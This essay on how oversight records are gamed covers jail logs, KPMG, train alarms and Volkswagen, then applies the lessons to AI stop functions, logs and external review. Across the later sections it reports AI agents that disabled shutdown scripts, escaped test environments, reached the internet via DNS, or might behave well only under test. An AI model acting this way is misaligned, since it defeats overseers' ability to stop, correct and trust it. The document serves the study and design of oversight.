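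## How have oversight records been gamed in other regulated fields?

When a reviewer reverses sound decisions to meet a target, the record of those reversals is still accurate. In other regulated fields, people have signed for checks they never made, improved files before an inspection, acknowledged warnings without taking them in, and sold cars that had low emissions only in laboratory tests. Official investigators examined these cases in detail, so we can compare the records with what happened.

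### Guards who signed for checks they hadn't made

The Metropolitan Correctional Center, a federal jail in Manhattan, kept some prisoners apart from the rest in a Special Housing Unit. Two officers had to count them at fixed times and sign a slip for each count. Officers also had to walk around the unit every 30 minutes and record the time. One of the prisoners there in August 2019 was Jeffrey Epstein, a financier facing sex-trafficking charges, who had apparently attempted suicide on 23 July.

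Jail staff had signed slips for inmate counts at 4 p.m., 10 p.m., midnight, 3 a.m. and 5 a.m. for the night of 9 August, when Jeffrey Epstein killed himself. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General (DOJ OIG, 2023) found that staff had made none of the counts due after 4 p.m. and no rounds after about 10:40 p.m. They had missed about 15 rounds in a row by the time guards found his body at about 6:30 a.m.

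The U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleged in *Correctional Officers Charged With Falsifying Records On August 9th And 10th* that two guards had spent much of their shift sitting at their desk and browsing the internet. Prosecutors later dropped the charges after the guards met agreed conditions. The rule that two officers must make each inmate count gave no protection, because both had skipped the work and had a reason to sign the record.

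Nearly all the cameras in and around the unit had stopped recording in late July. Prosecutors had just enough footage to contradict the slips and allege that nobody had entered the area where Epstein was held. The unit's own staff were responsible for making sure that the cameras worked. DOJ OIG also found that other employees had created false records on earlier dates. If no prisoner came to harm on those dates, nobody had much reason to check the paperwork against other evidence.

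A similar case a few years later showed how easily the evidence can be lost. DOJ OIG (2024) found that two officers at a federal prison had skipped several rounds around the time of an assault that killed a prisoner, and had falsified the log. Staff photocopied the log and put the original back in its binder, and the prison routinely destroyed it about 30 days later, which made it harder to prosecute the officers. The Bureau of Prisons also had no standard form for recording rounds.

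In AI oversight, the equivalent is an approval record for a review that never took place. A benefits reviewer who is behind schedule might run a script that approves the last 200 files, or a manager might approve them from the reviewer's account. This is worse than the hasty signing at Cigna, where a doctor at least clicked on each batch. The log would show that a person had reviewed every file, and the office might believe it.

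### Auditors who improved their files before an inspection

In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the accounting firms that audit companies. Each year its inspectors choose a sample of audits and read the working papers, where auditors record what they did. In its 2013 inspections, the PCAOB found deficiencies in 23 of the 50 KPMG audits it examined. KPMG wanted better results, and in 2015 it hired a PCAOB official, Brian Sweet, who brought confidential inspection plans with him.

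*In the Matter of KPMG LLP* (2019), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order whose facts KPMG admitted, describes a leak of planned audit inspections. In March 2016, an employee of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) who was angry about missing a promotion phoned a former colleague at KPMG and read out the names of 13 clients whose audits the PCAOB planned to inspect. KPMG had already issued its reports on those clients' accounts, but auditing standards allowed 45 days after a report to assemble the final file, so KPMG could still edit the papers.

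Senior partners had colleagues review the audit papers for seven banks on the list and suggest revisions. To hide the purpose, one partner told the teams responsible for 35 banks that the firm was just finishing a routine monitoring programme. The revisions could make the files look better, but they came too late to improve the audits, because auditors have to finish their checks before they issue a report, and investors already had these reports.

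Inspectors had often criticised how KPMG tested banks' loan-loss allowances, the sums banks set aside for loans that borrowers may not repay. In 2016 they did not criticise its testing of the general allowance at any bank, and singled out two of the revised audits as especially good. One KPMG partner worried that if the firm didn't get the list again, the deficiencies might return and be difficult to explain.

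The scheme came out in 2017, after Sweet warned a partner that the PCAOB was going to inspect one of her audits. The partner suspected that he was using confidential information. Her concerns reached the firm's management, which told the PCAOB. The PCAOB then inspected ten other bank audits and found that six had deficiencies in the work on loan-loss allowances.

If each bank audit had a 60 per cent chance of such a deficiency, the chance that all seven would avoid one is 0.4⁷, or about one in 600. The comparison is rough, because the inspectors may have looked harder after the scandal and the two sets of findings may not cover exactly the same parts of the allowance. But it's hard to believe that KPMG's work had improved as much as the first results suggested.

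Sweet had also handed over a list of the audits inspectors had chosen in 2015, but the SEC found no sign that anyone had altered a file that time. KPMG had already locked the papers for all but two of those audits. The leak did much less damage when it came after the files had closed. KPMG now locks its electronic papers within two business days of issuing a report.

The SEC's settlement announcement, *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019), also describes cheating in the firm's training exams. The web link to an exam contained the pass mark, and some auditors edited the link to lower it. A few passed with fewer than a quarter of their answers correct. An organisation that offers training certificates as evidence of its reviewers' competence should therefore be able to show how the reviewers earned them.

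In Britain, KPMG staff created documents specifically for inspections of their audits and gave them to the inspectors. The Financial Reporting Council's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) summarises a disciplinary tribunal's findings. One inspection covered the audit of the 2016 accounts of Carillion, a construction and services company that collapsed in 2018. KPMG staff wrote minutes of meetings and a paper on how they had chosen contracts to test, then presented these as documents from the time of the audit. The tribunal found the paper falsely claimed that the team had done certain audit work. It made a similar finding about a paper for the audit of another company, Regenersis.

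KPMG's fine fell from £20 million to £14.4 million because it had reported the misconduct itself, cooperated and made admissions. The case did not allege that the audits were defective. A false document doesn't prove that the work was bad, since people sometimes do the work and fail to write it down. But it does prevent an inspector from using the file to judge the work, much as missing files did in the FBI's surveillance applications.

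A benefits office could do the same if it knew in advance which 50 decisions an auditor would read. Staff could reopen those files and write a thoughtful reason for each approval, and a language model could draft all 50 in a few minutes. The auditor would find excellent documentation and might conclude that the other 1,950 decisions had received the same care. To prevent this, the auditor should choose the sample only after the files have closed. A second sample, taken without notice, would help show whether the first had received special treatment.

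### Train drivers who cancelled warnings by habit

British trains have an Automatic Warning System (AWS), which sounds a horn in the cab when the next signal is anything other than green. The brakes come on unless the driver presses a button to cancel the warning. The driver then stays in control of the train, and a dial displays a yellow and black "sunflower" as a reminder. A recorder on the train can log each press, which shows that the driver acknowledged the warning.

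Train drivers don't always take in the warnings they acknowledge. In *Assessing the Human Factors risks in extending the use of AWS*, McLeod, Walker and Mills surveyed 277 drivers. Of these, 155 (56 per cent) said they had cancelled a warning "automatically" at least once, though most of them said it had happened only a few times. The researchers also examined recorder data containing 11 horn warnings. In seven cases the driver was pressing the button before the horn sounded, and in the other four the average response took 0.6 seconds.

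These 11 cases are a small sample, and an early press isn't necessarily careless, because a driver can see the track magnet that sets off the horn. But someone who cancels a warning before it sounds can't have learned anything from it. The driver's next action doesn't show whether the early press was careless either. The driver accelerated after five of the 11 warnings, which McLeod and colleagues consider mostly appropriate, since the same horn also sounds for things like speed restrictions that may require no braking.

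Drivers' habit of cancelling warnings without checking the signal sometimes contributes to an accident or a near miss. In August 2007 a train passed a red signal at Didcot in southern England. The Rail Accident Investigation Branch (2008) thought the likely causes included the driver's cancelling two warnings in quick succession without checking the signal. Queensland's railway has a similar system, and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Automatic warning system alert limitations* warns that drivers may get used to an alarm that sounds the same for a red signal as for less urgent ones. In 2025 the operator described better training and a plan to replace the system over many years. The bureau welcomed these measures but closed the issue as "not addressed".

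### The pedal that an unconscious driver could hold down

On 31 January 2003 a passenger train left Waterfall, south of Sydney, accelerated to about 117 kilometres an hour and overturned on a curve. The driver and six of the 47 passengers died. The NSW Ministry of Transport's *Waterfall Railway Safety Investigation* concluded that the driver had very probably become incapacitated, possibly because of a heart condition.

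The train had a "deadman" pedal to protect against this. The driver had to hold it in a middle position, and too much or too little pressure would cut the power and apply the brakes. In effect, the pedal's position served as a sign that a conscious driver was at the controls. However, the weight of the legs alone could hold the pedal in position if the driver weighed more than about 110 kilograms, and this driver weighed about 118.

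The operator, the State Rail Authority, had known about the problem for years. An instructor reported it in November 1988, and in 1991 the manufacturer conceded that it could theoretically occur with a driver above 115 kilograms. The investigators found no evidence that anyone had made the pedal safer. Drivers tested the system every day, and every 90 days maintenance staff pressed the pedal down until a light came on. The pedal also passed its tests after the accident. The tests checked only that the mechanism worked, so they could not show whether it could tell an unconscious driver from a conscious one.

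The investigators tested this by having three police volunteers of about the driver's height and weight pretend to be incapacitated in a simulator. Further tests on a moving train gave similar results. The investigators also looked for signs that drivers had wedged the pedal down. In a random sample of 29 cars, every one had wear marks that matched a flag stick wedged against the pedal, and eight had a gum-like substance, apparently to hold a stick in place. Maintenance staff may have made some of the marks, so the marks don't show how many drivers did this. Drivers had complained of strain injuries from the system, which may have given some of them a reason to wedge the pedal.

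A guard at the other end of the train could also have applied the emergency brake. But guards hadn't been trained to recognise a speeding train, and some were reluctant to challenge a driver. Nobody had ever put the train's two data loggers into service.

Unlike a deadman pedal, a vigilance system requires the driver to do something at intervals. The Waterfall train didn't have one, and a report for the official inquiry concluded that a modern version would have stopped it in time. But a vigilance system must also be able to distinguish a person's actions from a machine's. In August 2014, two freight trains collided at Hoxie, Arkansas, killing two crew members. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Collision of Two Union Pacific Railroad Freight Trains* that the crew of one train had fallen asleep and that an automatic horn had kept their vigilance device from working.

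The Federal Railroad Administration's *Locomotive Alerters Resetting Without Direct Engineer Action* (2015) describes a collision involving a train with an alerter, a device that sounded an alarm if the driver did nothing for a certain time and braked the train if there was still no response. The driver had switched on a horn that repeated its warning pattern by itself for over four minutes. In tests of a similar locomotive, each blast restarted the alerter's timer as if the driver had just acted. The agency couldn't say whether an alarm would have prevented the collision. Its rules for newer locomotives already required direct action by the driver to restart the timer, and would cover older ones from 2017.

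A rule of this kind would prevent a machine's response from being counted as a person's, but people could still respond by reflex. In 1991 the NTSB recommended research into a device that would require some thought to reset. The Federal Railroad Administration eventually decided not to spend more money on the idea because it expected automatic train control to make the device unnecessary. The NTSB replied in 1997 that automatic train control wouldn't be widespread enough for the foreseeable future.

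A developer who approves commands by reflex leaves the same kind of record as a driver who cancels a horn before hearing it. A browser extension that clicks "approve" would do what the horn did at Hoxie. A benefits office could make reflex approval harder by requiring reviewers to enter the income from the payslip before they sign. This would take longer, and reviewers might learn to copy the model's figure, so the office would have to check some entries against the payslips.

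### Cars that ran cleanly only during tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars met the US limits when officials tested them in the laboratory, so the test results were accurate. But the company had installed software that detected an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

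The official emissions test followed a fixed procedure, which made it easy for software to recognise. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's notice to Volkswagen, which lists what the software used to detect a test: the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running, and the air pressure. During a laboratory test, the wheels turn on rollers while the steering wheel stays still, which rarely happens on a road.

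The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, had commissioned researchers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from two Volkswagens and a BMW on the road and in a laboratory. The BMW generally stayed within the limit on the road, so ordinary driving alone couldn't explain the Volkswagens' results. *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*, from California's air regulator, CARB, reports that these findings led CARB and the EPA to investigate. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015, after the agencies demanded an explanation.

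Neither manufacturers' checks on cars already in use nor the EPA's own laboratory tests had revealed the problem. More tests of the same kind wouldn't have helped, because the software would have detected those too. The calculations that give a narrower range for a larger sample assume that the tested cases behave like the untested ones, and here they didn't.

In AI oversight, this can happen with either the human reviewers or the AI. Reviewers who know that an audit runs for the first week of each quarter may read every file that week and skim for the next 12. An AI agent might ask permission for risky actions in a test environment but not in ordinary work, even if nobody programmed it to, because it has learned to tell the two apart. In both cases the test log would be accurate but would be weak evidence of what happens outside the test.

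### Why the record and the work drift apart

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many of their formal rules because others expect them to, whether or not the rules help with the work. Following every rule exactly might even get in the way, so organisations keep their official procedures separate from their daily work, which Meyer and Rowan called decoupling. Decoupling can last for a long time because people trust one another to act in good faith, and because inspections become ceremonial and nobody expects them to find much.

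Decoupling fits the jail quite well. The signed slips met the Bureau of Prisons' requirements whether or not anyone had counted the prisoners. DOJ OIG also found long-standing staff shortages and a widespread disregard for the bureau's policies, so replacing two guards wouldn't have solved the problem. The theory explains less about KPMG or Volkswagen, where people knew exactly what the inspectors were looking for and worked hard to deceive them, rather than just neglecting a procedure they thought pointless.

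In *The Audit Society* (1997), the accounting scholar Michael Power argued that as audits spread through public life, auditors increasingly examined organisations' systems of control instead of the work itself. They might, for example, check that a hospital has a procedure for reviewing mistakes without looking at how it treats patients. An organisation can then pass by documenting its procedures well. Power also thought audits could distort the work, because people put more effort into whatever leaves evidence for the auditor.

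The State Rail Authority had a safety management system full of good principles, but the NSW Ministry of Transport saw no sign that some line managers applied them. The rail regulator lacked the expertise and resources to examine the system effectively, so many of its weaknesses stayed hidden. Managers seemed to worry less about the trains because they believed the audited system was solid.

Still, the accident doesn't show that auditing a system of control is useless. According to the investigators, a coordinated register of hazards should have alerted the organisation to the pedal problem. A competent auditor who asked for that register would have found that it didn't exist. Power's criticism applies best to auditors who accept a description of the controls and never test them. An auditor of AI oversight makes this mistake by confirming that a benefits office has a policy on overrides without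 entering an override to see what happens.

### Evidence that audits can help

Randomised experiments suggest that inspections can reduce wrongdoing, not just teach people to hide it. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Each project normally had about a 4 per cent chance of a government audit, but officials told a randomly chosen group of villages that an audit was certain. Independent engineers then estimated what each road should have cost, partly by digging samples out of it. The promise of an audit reduced the unexplained share of spending by eight percentage points.

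The audits didn't eliminate corruption, and project officials in the audited villages gave more jobs to relatives, a practice auditors were less likely to object to. But Olken measured the benefit in the roads themselves, not in paperwork, so better bookkeeping can't explain it.

Audits can also fail when the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, studied industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants normally hired their own environmental auditors, who tended to report emissions just under the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors falsely reported plants as compliant far less often, and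 the plants then cut their pollution.

The KPMG case also offers some evidence in favour of inspections. The PCAOB's early criticism evidently worried the firm's leaders, who set up a genuine programme to improve bank audits before some of them began using stolen lists. When the PCAOB then inspected audits of ten banks that weren't on the stolen list, it found the kind of deficiencies missing from its first results. Pressure from inspections had led people to try to improve as well as to cheat, so weakening the inspections would have removed the reason to do either.

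### Comparing the record with something else

Most of these deceptions failed when someone compared the official record with evidence from another source. For each case, the table gives a similar check for AI oversight and one way that check might fail.

| Case | Evidence from another source | Similar check for a benefits office | How the check might fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan jail | Video of the unit | Compare approvals with the document system's list of who opened each file | The reviewer opened the file but didn't read it |
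| KPMG in the US | New inspections of ten other banks | Draw a fresh sample from files that are already closed | Somebody leaks the new sample |
| Waterfall | Volunteers of the driver's size on the same kind of train | Plant defective files and see whether the reviewer stops them | The planted files are easier than real ones |
| Hoxie | Recorder and camera on another locomotive in the train | Check whether approvals came from a person or a script | The script imitates a person's timing |
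| Volkswagen | Emissions measured on the road | Recalculate a random sample of ordinary claims from the original documents | The claimants' documents are incomplete |

Sometimes an insider raises the alarm first. At KPMG in the US, a partner noticed something odd, and management could have kept quiet about it. Organisations therefore need to make it safe for staff to report suspicions, and the reduced fine in Britain gave other firms a reason to come forward. But whether a colleague becomes suspicious is a matter of luck, and it was the new inspections that showed how misleading the first results had been.

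A source's independence depends on who could have altered it or switched it off. The jail's cameras were a weak safeguard because the people they recorded were also supposed to keep them running. A benefits office has the same problem if the reviewers' manager controls both the approval log and the list of opened files. It would be better for another department or an outside auditor to hold the list of opened files and decide when to compare it with the log.

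Like a short review time, a mismatch between the two sources can have an innocent explanation, such as the use of a paper copy. Someone therefore has to ask about it before treating it as fraud.

Each such comparison might take a minute, and the auditor doesn't need to be an expert on benefits. Suppose that 5 per cent of the reviewer's 2,000 approvals were for files that nobody opened. If an auditor compares 60 randomly chosen approvals with the list of opened files, the chance of finding at least one false entry is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. A clean result would suggest that the reviewer had opened nearly all the files, but an expert would still have to check whether the decisions were good.

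## Does the stop work, and can the record be trusted?

Suppose the benefits office discovers at 10:00 that its model is wrongly refusing claims, and the manager pauses it. The log records the stop with the time, the manager's name and a good reason. But the refusal letters already in a separate print queue keep printing for another 40 minutes. At 120 letters an hour, 80 more go out after the stop.

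Nobody falsified anything, and the manager was right to act. But the entry shows when the manager gave the command, not when it took effect. Anyone who treats such an entry as evidence of control assumes that the stop function worked and that the log is complete and accurate.

### Why a stop function can fail unseen

People rarely use an emergency stop, so it can break without anyone noticing. Chemical plants have this problem with valves that should close only in an emergency. *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry*, by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, distinguishes safe failures from dangerous ones. A safe failure may shut the plant down for no reason, which people notice, but a dangerous failure can stay hidden until an emergency, when it may keep the safety system from working.

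Anthropic had a hidden failure of this kind. It runs filters meant to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the filters did not run on these contractor chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The number of blocked requests in those chats would have been zero, the same as if the filters had worked and nobody had asked for anything dangerous.

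Plant operators look for hidden failures with proof tests, in which they trigger the safety function on purpose and repair whatever doesn't work. Engineers use a simple approximation to decide how often to test:

average unavailability ≈ undetected failure rate × test interval ÷ 2.

Unavailability is the probability that the function would fail if somebody needed it. It is zero just after a successful test, and by the next test it grows to about the failure rate times the time between tests. The average is about half that.

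Suppose a stop button develops one hidden failure in ten years on average, or 0.1 a year. If the office tests it yearly, the average unavailability is 0.1 × 1 ÷ 2, or 5 per cent. If nobody tests it for ten years, the formula gives 50 per cent, but HSE's *Partial Proof Testing Example* warns that this approach works only for small values. The approximation assumes that the chance of failure grows in a straight line, although a button that has already failed can't fail again. For a constant failure rate, the exact average is

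1 − (1 − *e*⁻ˣ) / *x*,

where *x* is the failure rate times the interval. With ten years between tests, *x* is 1 and the average is about 37 per cent. By the end of the tenth year, there is a 63 per cent chance that the button no longer works.

Software doesn't physically wear out, so its failure rate is less likely to be constant. A stop function usually breaks because somebody changed something around it. For example, an update might move the model to a new server while the button still controls the old one. The office should test after every major change as well as once a year. It should also test before first use, because the formula assumes that the function worked at the start, and that may be false. Anthropic's filters, for example, apparently didn't run on the contractor chats until April 2026.

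Ordinary interruptions can serve as proof tests if somebody confirms that they took effect. A developer who rejects several commands a day would soon notice if the agent ran them anyway. This is a strength of interruption records, but the interruptions test only the part of the stop function that people use. For example, rejecting a command at a prompt doesn't test the button that halts every agent in the company.

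HSE's example shows how much the untested parts matter. An imaginary valve has 0.016 dangerous failures a year, and the plant shuts down for a full test every four years, so the average unavailability is 3.2 per cent. If the operator also moves the valve part of the way every three months, the unavailability falls to 1.5 per cent. This partial test can reveal a stuck valve, but not one that fails to close completely. Even hourly partial tests couldn't bring the unavailability below 1.4 per cent, because 0.007 of the 0.016 failures a year can be found only by the full test. An office that presses the pause button every morning and watches a status light turn red is running the same kind of partial test, and would never find out about the print queue.

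### What a stop drill should measure

A stop drill is a proof test of the whole arrangement, including the staff.

| What to measure | How to measure it | A failure the log could hide |
|---|---|---|
| Time to halt | Time the gap between the command and the last effect | The stop entry says 10:00, but the last letter goes out at 10:40 |
| Work that continues elsewhere | Look for activity on other servers, in queues and by other agents | A scheduled job restarts the model overnight |
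| Irreversible actions | Try to reverse everything the system did in the past hour | A claimant has already acted on a wrong letter |
| Authority and will to stop | Give the person on duty a realistic fault without warning | The person waits for a manager who doesn't answer the phone |

Stopping an agent can take a long time even when monitoring is fast. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) cites OpenAI's account of an agent that used DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, to reach an external chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but nobody killed the run for another 2.5 hours. In that time, an agent that acts every three seconds could take 3,000 actions. The reviewer might have been working out what the agent was doing or waiting for permission, or there might have been a technical problem.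 Each cause of delay has a different remedy, so a drill should time each step separately.

Stopping an agent may not stop its work, because the agent may have started other agents, scheduled a job for later or left a program running on another machine. A stop function that also cancels the agent's passwords and network access will usually stop more of this work than one that only closes the agent's window.

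No stop function can reverse an email that somebody has read. Zhu and Cai make a similar point about robots and laboratory equipment, whose effects people can't always reset. Interrupting such actions is of little use unless it happens beforehand. *ComplianceAtlas* checks separately whether people can disregard, override and reverse an output, and whether they can do each quickly enough. An office could have a working stop button, as the AI Act requires, and still be unable to reverse a refusal.

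Some stop commands also work only if the model follows them. In tests that the non-profit Palisade Research published in 2025, some AI models disabled a shutdown script even when told to let it run. A drill should therefore test an external way to stop the system that the model can't change, not just a typed request.

A drill announced in advance tests the equipment but not the staff's willingness to stop the system, because everyone knows they are supposed to press the button. An unannounced drill tests both but may delay real payments. HSE accepts that operators can't test some components in the usual way while a process is running. The office could similarly hold most drills on a copy of the system, then check separately that the real one has the same connections.

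Companies can test barriers in the same way. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models got into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. A partner's test environment had internet access by mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) now asks partners to verify that the environment is sealed before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to break out under close supervision, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

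### Who writes the log?

Having an AI system write its own log is an easy way to get a detailed record. But an agent that reports "I stopped all running jobs" may be mistaken, and a badly behaved one could deceive its overseers. Rein argues that organisations should treat an AI's transcripts and reasoning as untrusted input, and should protect the systems that record them as security-critical infrastructure. At a minimum, the agent shouldn't have permission to edit its own log.

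Rein thinks current AIs are relatively bad at hiding misbehaviour, because recent incidents left a lot of evidence in logs and reasoning. That may not last. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening.

The organisation that uses the system can record events the system has no data on, such as a phone call in which a supervisor overruled a reviewer, but the organisation has an interest in looking careful. An outside party has less interest in making the organisation look careful, but usually sees less. The benefits office's bank, for example, could confirm that payments changed after an override, but couldn't explain why the reviewer made it.

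### What is missing from the log?

A log can mislead people even if every entry is true. *ComplianceAtlas* looks for gaps such as event types the software never captures, entries that don't identify the system version, and logs that people fill in by hand or only for a sample of events.

Sampling can badly distort the intervention rate. Suppose the organisation with the log of 10,000 actions and 50 stops keeps every stop but only one approval in ten to save space. The log would then contain 50 stops and 995 approvals, so the intervention rate would look like 4.8 per cent instead of 0.5. The log should also include a count of everything a person could have interrupted, ideally from a separate source. The office, for example, could compare its log with the number of letters the printer sent.

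Entries can also disappear too soon. The AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an office that keeps them for only six months could lose the entry before a claimant appeals in the seventh.

Even if the archive contains every event, somebody has to find the relevant ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) says that the company searched about 141,000 transcripts of tests in which Claude might have reached the internet, and found the three incidents it reported in July. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, a US non-profit that evaluates AI systems, staff found a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January.

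Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan had flagged. It found the same four incidents and no others as serious. This is reassuring, though the search could still have missed a case that neither the first scan nor Claude recognised. In July, Anthropic could honestly have said that it had found three incidents, even though its files already contained evidence of a fourth. It found that evidence because an outsider needed the transcripts.

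### What tamper evidence can protect

An append-only log accepts new entries but no changes or deletions. A hash chain helps people detect whether somebody has got round that restriction. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and in practice nobody can find a different text with the same one. In a chain, each fingerprint depends on the one before it:

fingerprint *n* = hash(entry *n*, fingerprint *n* − 1).

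If someone at the benefits office changes entry 500 from "approved" to "overridden", the entry no longer matches its fingerprint. If they replace that fingerprint, entry 501 no longer matches its own, and so on to the end of the log.

A forger who controls the entire log can recalculate every fingerprint from entry 500 onwards in moments. The office therefore has to give the latest fingerprint regularly to someone it doesn't control, such as an outside auditor. In the 1990s the company Surety began publishing fingerprints of its records in the New York Times, so anyone who wanted to rewrite those records unnoticed would have had to alter the printed newspapers too.

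The table assumes that an auditor receives the latest fingerprint every evening.

| Problem | Would the auditor detect it from the chain? |
|---|---|
| Someone changes or deletes an entry from last week | Yes |
| Someone deletes an entry from this afternoon and rebuilds the chain | No |
| The software never recorded an override | No |
| A reviewer approved 200 files with a script | No |
| The log contains a stop that never took effect | No |

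A hash chain lets people detect changes to an entry once somebody outside holds its fingerprint, but it can't make the entry true. If the Manhattan jail had used one for its inmate counts, the chain would have preserved the false slips. It would have been more useful against KPMG's revisions, because an inspector with the earlier fingerprints could have seen that someone had changed the files.

### The example of flight recorders

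Aircraft flight recorders avoid some of these weaknesses by measuring events directly. They record cockpit sound and data such as speed, altitude and the positions of the controls. Investigators can compare what the pilots did with how the aircraft responded, whereas a typical record of a stop contains only the command. After a serious accident, a government investigator, not the airline, takes charge of the recorders. Airlines also have to check periodically that the recorders work.

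Flight recorders still have gaps. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines jet in flight. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the latest two hours, and nobody switched it off in time, so it recorded over the incident. That December, both recorders on a Jeju Air jet stopped about four minutes before it crashed in South Korea. In both cases, though, investigators knew that a recording should have existed and could see what was missing. With an AI company's logs, an outsider may not know there is anything to ask for.

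### What METR could see at Anthropic

In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February. Misaligned models are those that pursue goals their developers didn't intend. METR reviewed the report's assessment of misalignment risk in October.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could read material that the public couldn't, but they couldn't examine the logs or the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but did neither. METR made minor changes after feedback from the company without changing its conclusions.

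METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

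A company can therefore publish accurate evidence and still give readers too favourable a view of its oversight. This doesn't prove that Anthropic withheld the examples to look better, since companies also keep things secret for security or commercial reasons. But someone with only the public version couldn't have known how much the missing examples mattered.

Anthropic bases its case for a low rating partly on monitoring and partly on arguments that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment it doesn't know about is very unlikely. The report includes a section on the limitations of Anthropic's monitoring. At the end of August, the company acknowledged that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. It had watched some high-risk evaluations in real time, but had generally run automated checks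 on only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic has since extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its most advanced agents. It has also added a check that blocks attempts to escape from a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. These changes address weaknesses, but an outsider would need test results to know how well they work.

METR had much better access for two reviews, published in November, of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic shared a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose any redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models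 was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers can see where they have to trust its judgement without being able to check it. METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second evaluator with the same access could show whether someone else would interpret it the same way.
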